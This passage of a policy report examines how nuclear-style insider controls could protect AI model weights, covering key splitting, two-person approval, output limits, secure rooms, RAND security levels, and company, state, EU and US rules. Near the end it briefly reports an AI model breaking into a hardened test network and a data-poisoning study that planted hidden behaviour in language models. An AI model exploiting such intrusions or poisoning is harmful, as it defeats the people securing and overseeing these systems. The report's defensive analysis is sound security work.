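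Keys are probably the best of the three models for weights, because machines need to use both and people rarely need to see either. Weights have the advantage of being large, which makes it possible to slow a thief down.

### Splitting the key to stored weights

A developer can encrypt its stored weights, which scrambles the file so that a thief who copies it can't read the contents without the key. The two people then have to guard a 32-byte key instead of a file of several terabytes.

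The company could cut the key in half and give each person one half, but if either of them lost their half, nobody could open the file. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which lets any two members of a larger group rebuild the key.

Shamir's method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. The arithmetic uses remainders, as on a clock. With a modulus of 13, for example, 15 becomes 2, the remainder when 15 is divided by 13.

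Suppose the secret is 7 and the computer picks a random slope of 4. The share of holder number x is then:

7 + 4x (mod 13)

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 |

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 2 first find the line's slope by subtracting holder 1's share from holder 2's. This gives 2 − 11 = −9, which is the same as 4 when the modulus is 13. They then subtract the slope from holder 1's share to find where the line meets the vertical axis. The result, 11 − 4 = 7, is the secret. Holders 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, would get the same answer.

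Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because she knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 11. It could be 0 with a slope of 11, 1 with a slope of 10, and so on through all 13 possibilities, all equally likely. Real systems use the same method with a prime modulus larger than any possible key. To require three people, they replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

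Adding holders makes the company less likely to lose the key but creates more pairs who could conspire. Five holders can lose three of their five shares and still recover the key, and they form 10 possible pairs, while twenty holders form 190. RAND prioritizes secrecy at the highest of its five security levels, where it rules out any alternative way of retrieving keys.

When a holder leaves, the company can issue new shares with a new slope. With a slope of 5, holder 2's new share is 4. If the departed holder 1 combined that share with her old share of 11, she would get 5 instead of the correct 7. But two old shares would still give 7, so the company also has to destroy the old shares or encrypt the weights again with a new key.

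Splitting a key between two people no longer helps if they rebuild it on one person's laptop, because that person can keep a copy and will never need the other again. They should rebuild it inside a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a key without revealing it. The same device should also create the key, because a person who created it would know the whole key from the start.

Splitting the key works best for backups and retired models, which a company seldom opens. It is impractical for servers that must be able to restart at any hour without two people present to enter their shares. Once a server has decrypted the weights, the split key no longer protects them.

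### Approving what runs on the weights

For weights in use, the two-person rule has to apply to the code that can reach them. Multi-party authorization is a software control that blocks an action until a second authorized person approves it. Suppose an engineer wants to test a model on a new set of questions. The process could work like this:

1. She submits her code, names the model it will load, and states where the results will go and how large they will be.
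2. The system computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The system assigns a reviewer from another team, who reads the code and approves that fingerprint.
4. The cluster checks the fingerprint, runs the job and withdraws its access to the weights when it ends.
5. The system records the request, the approval and the amount of data sent in a log that neither person can edit.

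The fingerprint prevents the engineer from getting approval for one program and running another.

RAND introduces controls of this kind at its third security level, the first designed to stop insiders. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they happen, even if this causes a significant delay. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy of the weights, and RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make such copies. It warns that an approval rule is worthless if engineers can get around it, for instance by using a command that forces a change through.

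The same control can help against sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend requiring more than one person to approve the release of a model, a change to its training data, or an update to the filters that remove harmful data. They also want someone to check independently that the model a company releases is the one it approved.

Approving a login is a much weaker control than approving an action. A colleague who approves an administrator's two-hour login to the storage system has checked who she is and perhaps why she wants access, but not what she will do there, and one of her commands could copy the weights. The NSA had a similar problem when it controlled who entered its data centers but did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside. The company could instead ask the colleague to approve each sensitive command, or to watch the session with the power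 to stop it.

To judge a request, the reviewer needs to see the actual code or command, because an engineer can describe a theft as a backup. The reviewer also needs to know which weights the code will load, where the output will go, how large it will be, and what has changed since the last approved version. How often the code will run matters too, because small reads can add up. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which can extract the whole model if someone runs it enough times.

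Few people could review every job this carefully. A developer can reduce the work by offering narrow interfaces that its security team has already checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only text. RAND suggests a similar interface for further training that lets researchers exchange intermediate results with the model but not read its weights. Reviewers could then concentrate on the jobs that these interfaces can't handle.

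For emergencies, a company can keep a separate account that one administrator may open alone. Opening it should alert several other people at once, the access should expire within an hour or two, and a second person should review the log the next day. The account shouldn't be able to decrypt or export the weights, because the next-day review would come too late to stop a theft. At its highest security level, RAND instead accepts longer outages by barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to fix a critical fault.

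### Protecting weights inside the processor

An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator who controls that server can usually read its memory. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to prevent this. The chip encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it. A separate system sends the key that decrypts the weights only if this hash matches one on a list of approved software, so an administrator who loads an altered program doesn't get the key.

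The two-person rule can then apply to the list. Two people approve each new program once, and the hardware enforces their decision on every server at any hour. This is much better than relying on two people to supervise a repair at night, when they are tired.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use. RAND also calls for developing something like a hardware security module for AI, which would hold the weights and run the model without releasing them, and would be the nearest equivalent to a cipher machine.

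The hardware cannot check whether an approved program is safe. If two reviewers mistakenly approve code that sends out the weights, the chip will run it. A flaw in the chip could also expose the memory, and the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Limiting what leaves

A company can also limit how much data its servers can send out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. Unlike code review, this limit doesn't depend on recognizing a thief's program.

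The effect depends on the limit and on how far a thief can shrink the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, although its main tests used small models. The table applies those figures to a one-terabyte file. The lowest limit in the table is RAND's example for a research server.

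| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 18 years | 2.9 years |

If data can leave the network at only one megabit per second, the security team would have about three months to notice the theft of an uncompressed file. If the highest compression estimate holds for frontier models, the team might have less than a day. Even with that much compression, the strictest limit would give the team years. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

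RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months if the file were ten times smaller. The 50 allowances add up to 60% of the one-terabyte model a year, while RAND elsewhere suggests a total of less than 1% a year. A company would therefore need a limit on the whole group as well as on each person, and a second person should have to approve any increase in either.

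Strict output limits are much harder to apply to a public service. If 100 million customers each received 5,000 words a day, the company would legitimately send out about three terabytes of text daily, and a thief could try to hide weights in that traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

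*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial answer. Ordinary text compresses well, and weights are generally harder to compress, so a company that compressed its outgoing text could lower its cap on outgoing data. It could also keep its most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full reply to the customer and ask the stronger model only questions with very short answers. This arrangement would probably reduce quality somewhat, and it would not suit researchers who study the stronger model.

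For now, output limits look most useful on research clusters and backup storage, where little data needs to leave. They don't stop someone from removing a drive from a server, so the building still needs guards and locks.

### Secure reading rooms

Some people need to work with the weights more freely than a narrow interface allows. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose that outside auditors do this in secure rooms like those the nuclear industry and intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. Guards protect the room, shielding blocks sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. Inside, auditors can examine the model however they like.

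The proposal responds to the Mistral and LLaMA leaks, both of which began when the developer gave the full weights to outsiders. A developer could avoid such leaks by only letting auditors send questions and read answers, but Volkov and colleagues argue that this leads to poor audits, because much research on a model's inner workings requires deeper access.

RAND's approved ways of using weights include a similar arrangement, in a room that at most 50 people may enter. Engineers could run any code on an isolated computer or network, as long as no storage device entered or left the room. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand.

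A reading room makes stealing weights more like stealing plutonium, because a thief has to carry something out and guards can search for it. The nuclear practice of having two people in the room, each able to see the other, then makes sense again. But a storage device is much easier to hide than plutonium. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and it gives off no radiation for a detector to find. RAND expects that keeping digital devices out may become harder over time.

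Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop with no working USB port, printer connection or video output. It would only display work running on the company's servers, and the company could lock it remotely if the user behaved strangely. The NRC has proposed something similar for security plans. Volkov and colleagues have not worked out the costs of either option. They ask whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or to a tenth, and leave the question for later work.

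### What remains exposed

An administrator who can add an approver, change the list of trusted software or raise the output limit could defeat most of these protections alone. Changes to those settings therefore need two-person approval even more than ordinary jobs do, and the company should regularly test whether any single account can make them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives, too, can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

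Attackers may also find a flaw in the control software and bypass the second person. An AI model has already broken into a hardened test network unaided, so developers should expect attackers to use AI to search for such flaws quickly and cheaply. RAND recommends keeping the code that can reach the weights as small as possible and regularly comparing it with a protected reference copy to detect changes. It also recommends independent layers of security so that one flaw is not enough to reach the weights, with two layers at its third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth.

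Reviewers can also approve something harmful because it looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which researchers hid an unwanted behavior in training data. An AI system that screened the data failed to remove the harmful examples, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A person checking millions of examples would be unlikely to do better. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion weights. If an insider added such data to a training set, two honest reviewers might approve it.

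## What do AI developers and governments already require?

No US or EU rule regulates people with access to model weights as closely as the NRC regulates people with access to a reactor. Researchers have written voluntary benchmarks, AI companies have written policies that they can revise, and a few laws require developers to publish and follow a security plan. Developers have adopted two-person approval more readily than any other nuclear measure. None of these benchmarks, policies or laws calls for drug or alcohol tests.

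### RAND's five levels

Many later documents build on the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND meant the levels as a rough way to match protections to attackers, not as a standard for certifying companies.

| Level | Attacker | Who may reach the weights | Vetting and observation | Two-person controls |
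|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | None |
| 2 | Skilled hackers looking for easy targets | Relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team | Regular training and mock phishing attacks | None |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 100 people through systems with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies | Background checks on all staff, screening every six months for people with access, and an insider-threat program | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and several approve each full copy |
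| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | As level 3 | A reliability program like the military's, and occasional integrity tests | No individual or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | As level 3, with stricter isolation | As level 4, plus personal protection against threats | Nobody interacts with the system alone |

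Most of the staff measures begin at level 3. People with access to weights or other sensitive systems would undergo "extensive screening" every six months, while nuclear operators recheck even their network administrators only every three years. But RAND does not list what the screening should examine, as section 73.56 does, and instead refers companies to federal guides on insider threats. A company could meet the six-month interval by searching only criminal records, which would miss most of what a nuclear background check covers.

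Level 3 also includes training staff to report suspicious colleagues. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. For the sabotage cases that Bunn and Sagan cite, the figure was 97%. The two studies may have counted different things, but the gap suggests that colleagues are less likely to notice a thief than a saboteur, who often has an open grievance. An AI developer worried mainly about theft should probably expect less from behavioral observation than the sabotage figure implies.

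At level 4, RAND recommends putting people with direct access to weights through a program comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons. RAND's version would include some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND cites the Personnel Reliability Program's rules as amended in 2022, after the military had dealt with some of the faults that reviewers found in 2014.

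RAND concedes that nobody is sure how well integrity tests predict behavior, though some forms have deterred misconduct. It also recommends measures for people senior to the engineers, such as vetting investors who could pressure the company and making sure employees know how to contact the FBI if they suspect a senior official of giving someone illegitimate access. A program in which employees reported only to management could not handle that case.

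The level 5 measures address coercion more directly than the NRC's access rule does. Executives and people who handle sensitive material would receive bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which would make them harder to threaten or extort.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them was cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND's level 3 limits are looser than the first group wanted.

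No public audit shows which level each company has reached. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights, informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. It added that a few might have some level 4 protections and that others were well behind. Developers have added controls since.

### A draft standard for level 5

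RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of choosing to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

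The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level one to custody of the weights at level five. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews the person and their references.

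Obligations increase with access. From the third level, people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring also intensifies, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of how custodians use the most sensitive systems.

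The rules for entering a secure area come closest to nuclear practice. Only people at the fifth level may enter without a continuous escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Any operation on protected weights needs two approvals, at least one of them from a custodian. Nobody may write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, because all code must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature.

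Like section 73.56, the draft distinguishes people who may enter alone from people who need an escort. It goes further by requiring a second person even for those with the highest authorization. Thiergart and colleagues justify two approvals partly on the grounds that a company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can.

They also leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for level 5. The SL5 Task Force's later draft of the screening rule sets out two routes. Under the first, the government would investigate staff and decide on their access, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. Under the second, companies would themselves apply the five sensitivity levels, preferably with information from the government.

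### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has published more detail about protecting against insiders than most developers have. In October 2024 it described plans for several clearance levels, a structured insider-threat program, approval by more than one person for access to weights, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic still lists these plans on its page about the history of its safety policy, but labels them non-binding (Anthropic, 2026).

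Anthropic's approval system was in operation by May 2025, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under what the company calls two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. From this description, the second person appears to approve access for a limited time, not each command that the employee then runs. An approved employee could therefore still misuse the access, although the company also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold weights.

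Anthropic introduced these protections under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic classifies insider risk as "basic" or "sophisticated" according to the insider's access, not skill. The standard covers only basic insiders, who cannot get into systems that process the weights. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

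By this definition, everyone who can request access through the two-party system is a sophisticated insider. The system may well stop some of them from stealing weights, but Anthropic does not promise that its ASL-3 protections will stop them. Nuclear operators, by contrast, apply their strictest checks to the people whose jobs would let them do the most harm.

Until May 14, 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company called the change a minor revision and made it just over a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 and activating the standard.

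Anthropic's policy leaves out state programs that target the company, including those that recruit insiders, because the company expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not add much to such a state's ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for a state that already has weapons scientists, but less so for an engineer acting alone, who might sell the weights to a group that the model could help a great deal. Anthropic also said it would strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

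The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the ASL-3 standard, which covers corporate espionage teams, must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies supply computing power to Anthropic, so some of their people may be able to reach machines that hold its weights. A defender could answer that these people count as sophisticated insiders, since the definition depends on access, not employer. Critics find this reading strained, because most people take a company's insiders to be its own staff. Anthropic requires its partners to have protections against insiders and controls on who can approve access, but it has not published how those partners vet their staff.

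Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Once its models can greatly accelerate AI research, it also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. This would be a form of behavioral observation, but it would only cover what people do on company computers, not the debts and threats that a colleague might hear about.

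The recommendation for the industry is stricter. At the same threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not cause a catastrophe much more easily. Its controls would have to restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because if careful developers pause to add protections while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

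Critics say this leaves few firm promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as making almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Three more updates by the end of May 2026 changed some thresholds and gave the company's oversight trust more say over outside reviews. Anthropic's summaries of them mention no change on insiders.

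Outsiders also have trouble checking what the company does. Anthropic publishes its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets its security goals, only in redacted form, partly to keep attackers from learning about its protections. This is a sensible precaution, and nuclear plants also keep their security plans secret, but NRC inspectors can read those plans.

In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* in the newsletter attacksurfaceai. The account describes use of the model, not theft of its weights, but it still shows why a policy on insiders has to cover contractors.

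### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to OpenAI's 2024 post on securing its research infrastructure, more than one person must approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and the permission expires after a set period. The approval requirement is similar to Anthropic's two-party control. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes security controls a condition for handling its more dangerous models, but it does not limit how many people may access the weights or specify background checks.

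Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Most of RAND's staff measures begin at level 3, but the framework recommends general alignment with the levels and does not commit the company to each measure. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that the strictest protections make sense only if other developers adopt them too.

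### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties".

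The law therefore covers insiders but lets each developer decide what to do about them, without requiring vetting, observation, testing or a second approver. A company could break the law by skipping background checks it had promised, but might not if it had never promised them, so developers have a reason to promise less. Anthropic already keeps the documents it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53 separate from its wider safety policy.

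The law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that provision.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like SB 53, the act leaves decisions about staff to the company.

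### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. This applies to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, including American companies. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. The act itself does not mention vetting.

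The Commission published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must set a security goal that accounts for insider threats. They can replace the measures the code lists with others that achieve the same aims.

One of those measures is a background check on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, the ability to read or change unreleased weights, and on people who could get into the systems that manage that access. The code would therefore cover an administrator who never opens a weight file, just as section 73.56 covers the people who run a plant's networks. The code does not specify what the check must examine, who should decide on the result or how a rejected engineer could appeal.

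The code also includes training in recognizing and reporting insider threats, and a review at least every six months of who may access the weights. By comparison, nuclear operators must review their access lists for vital areas every 31 days. Under the code, companies should limit how many people can reach weights through weakly protected interfaces, but it sets no maximum and does not list approval by a second person among its measures.

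Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and it is not obvious how this fits with the code. Signatories to the code agree to consider insiders, whom the code does not divide into basic and sophisticated. Read plainly, the code's background checks therefore apply to the sophisticated insiders that the ASL-3 standard leaves out.

### US federal measures

Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI and apply it to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must address workforce risks, including insider threats, so it may eventually affect staff at some AI companies. Congress did not prescribe specific checks. The requirements would apply through defense contracts, so a developer without one would have no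 duties under the section.

Congress also used the act to order a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The measures to be considered include personnel vetting and clearances, but the playbook gives the government no new power over companies. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that the intelligence bill would direct the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers, because so much of the country's AI talent works for private companies.

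In June 2026 the White House directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI developers, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. It places no duty on companies, but the help could provide what Thiergart and colleagues say private vetting lacks.

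The government took a much blunter approach a week later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on June 30. Until then, the US government was in effect deciding which Anthropic employees could use the company's best models, based on nationality rather than trustworthiness. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees across the industry from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected.

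The government has also been developing a framework under which companies give it access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* reports that a group led by the NSA runs it and that the White House intends to keep it secret. It finds no legal basis for the arrangement, only government pressure. As long as the terms stay secret, the public cannot tell whether they set any conditions for a developer's staff.

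### Proposals for clearances

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made one of the most sweeping proposals. Aschenbrenner expected AI to surpass human abilities within years and thought Chinese spies could easily steal the results. He called for research staff to undergo security clearances, extreme vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. They would work in secure government-style facilities and have less freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from more than one person.

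He did not work out how such a system would operate day to day. Requiring approval for all code would go well beyond RAND's level 3, and approvers could hardly read every small experiment closely. The restriction on leaving is also stricter than anything in the NRC's access rule.

Clearances would also be difficult to use in practice. In the US, according to RAND, a government agency must sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. Model weights belong to private companies and are not normally classified, so working with them does not by itself qualify an engineer for a clearance. Thiergart adds that US clearance processes are too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens.

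Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel security and develop the missing protections. The government would put effort into building a workable system before anyone has to comply with it.

A more detailed proposal in Just Security is based on the plans that defense and chip companies use to control foreign employees' access to sensitive technology. For most staff, the company would do little more than check their immigration status and screen them against government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether those models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face questions about their foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and remain under continuous vetting. The company would judge them by the government's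 security clearance guidelines, which cover factors such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

The scheme follows the nuclear principle that checks should match the harm a person could do, and it treats foreign ties as evidence to weigh rather than grounds for exclusion. If a federal agency did the investigating, it could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation. Whether the company could lawfully act on it is a separate question. But the scheme mainly targets foreign influence, and its first two levels of checks would probably miss an engineer who planned to take files to an American rival, as xAI accuses Xuechen Li of doing.

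The table compares these measures with the four nuclear elements. "Left to company" means that the developer must address security but may choose how.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Vetting | Behavioral observation | Drug, alcohol or fatigue rules | Two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules | Yes, for license holders | Detailed checks and rechecks | Training and a duty to report | Yes | For weapons-usable material |
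| Security level 3 | No | Every six months for people with access | Training and reporting | None | For sensitive code and full copies |
| Security level 4 | No | Military-style reliability program | Some employee monitoring | None specified | As level 3, with stricter physical access |
| Draft SL5 standard | No | Five levels, repeated every 13 to 18 months | Increases with access | None | For weight operations and secure areas |
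| Anthropic's policies | Voluntary | No published standard | Planned AI review of activity logs | None | For access to weights |
| OpenAI's policies | Voluntary | No published standard | No published standard | None | For access to weight storage |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary | Through general alignment with RAND's levels | Same | None | Same |
| EU code of practice | Only on signatories, who may use alternatives | Background checks for people near the weights | Training and reporting | None | Not listed |
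| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Left to company | Left to company | None | Left to company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Left to company | Left to company | None | Left to company |
| Defense act, section 1513 | Through defense contracts | Framework must address insider threats | Same | None specified | None specified |
| Presidential memorandum 11 | No duty on companies | Offers government help | None specified | None specified | None specified |

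## How would these rules fit research that needs broad access to weights?

A nuclear plant can keep most of its staff out of a vital area because they have no work to do there. At an AI company, much of the technical staff works on the model itself, and many use its weights every day. Nuclear-style rules would suit such a company only if staff can do most of this work without reading or copying the weight file.

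### What each job needs

The table sorts the main kinds of work by whether they need only an interface, a job (code that the company's cluster runs on the weights) or raw weight access.

| Work | Usual need | When it needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Job | Raw access, to diagnose a damaged copy |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks | Job | Rarely |
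| Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples | Interface or job | Raw access, for some debugging |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Job | Raw access, for some research |
| Evaluation | Interface | Job, if the test retrains the model or looks inside it |
| Serving customers | Job | Permission to copy weights to new servers |
| Infrastructure | Neither, for most tasks | Permission to move weights or change who can reach them |
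| Outside testing | Interface | Job or raw access, for deeper tests |

During pretraining, the cluster regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers seldom need to open them because they mostly follow summary figures such as the model's error rate. They also try many ideas on small models first. RAND concentrates its research protections on work with large trained models, and a developer could exempt the small ones from the rules.

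In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights. The cluster then sends the new weights to the machines that generate the next attempts. Nobody could approve each copy by hand, so two people would have to approve the program that makes the copies and the list of machines that may receive them.

RAND's interface for further training would support reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A researcher would send in numbers representing the input and receive the output of the model's final layer. She would then send back how that output should change and receive the corresponding changes to the input. Customers can already fine-tune some models over the internet in a similar way, which suggests that routine work of this kind doesn't require direct access to the weights.

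Interpretability researchers have the strongest case for raw access to weights. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users the full weights, so it fits none of RAND's approved arrangements. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that some people think certain interpretability research requires free access to many of the weights, but others dispute this.

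Much of the field studies activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. These can quickly exceed a limit on outgoing data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. One token then yields two megabytes, and RAND's suggested monthly allowance of one gigabyte would run out after 500 tokens, less than a page of text. The researcher would have to run her analysis on the cluster and take out only the results. In Nevo's example, the cluster can send the numbers behind a chart, which are much smaller than the image, and the researcher's computer can draw it.

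### How many people have access?

In the same interview, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He agreed that hundreds of people, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, needed some form of access to do their work, but he thought far too many could read the whole file.

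That estimate is more than two years old, and newer figures are hard to find. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says one reason for secrecy is that a malicious insider could exploit details of a company's defenses, and it recommends giving most such details to regulators in confidence. The newsletter attacksurfaceai judges that frontier companies have security broadly equivalent to RAND's level 3, which would limit raw access to a few dozen people. But this judgment is about overall security, so it doesn't show that any company has cut the number of people with access that far.

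Nevo illustrates the danger of broad access with 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would never steal the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 300 such employees, that chance falls to 0.2%, so a theft would be almost certain. Either companies with hundreds of authorized people have had unreported thefts, or the real risk per person is well below 2%. Giving fewer people access still helps if the risk is lower. At a risk of one in a thousand per person, the chance of at least one theft would be 26% with 300 people and about 5% with 50.

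### A tiered scheme

A developer could combine the nuclear rules with RAND's limits on numbers as follows.

| Access | Who would have it | Checks on the person | Control on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight access | At most 50 people | Full vetting and regular rechecks | Manager re-approves each name monthly; work takes place in a secure room |
| Copying or moving weights | At most 20 people | Full vetting and regular rechecks | Second person approves each action |
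| Jobs on the weights | Most researchers | Background check and training in behavioral observation | Pre-approved types run at once; a reviewer reads the rest |
| Interface only | Other staff and most testers | Identity check and basic background check | Logging and usage limits |

The monthly list follows the 31-day rule for vital areas. RAND similarly recommends at level 3 that nobody have permanent access and that permissions be renewed periodically.

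Administrators who can change permissions should be counted among the people who can copy weights, because they could give themselves that access. A company with more than 20 such administrators would have to let fewer people change permissions or accept a higher limit. Engineers who serve the model could still install it on new machines every day with an automated program that two people had approved. They would need a new approval only to send weights to a new location.

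A company might safely exceed RAND's limit of 100 people running their own code on the weights if someone reviewed any unfamiliar code. It should still keep the output limit in case the reviewer missed something.

Even researchers who work only through an interface need an identity check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes impostors who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to seek remote IT jobs. An impostor hired for a minor job could later ask for more access, and colleagues who had worked with him for a year might see no reason to refuse.

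### A thousand jobs a day

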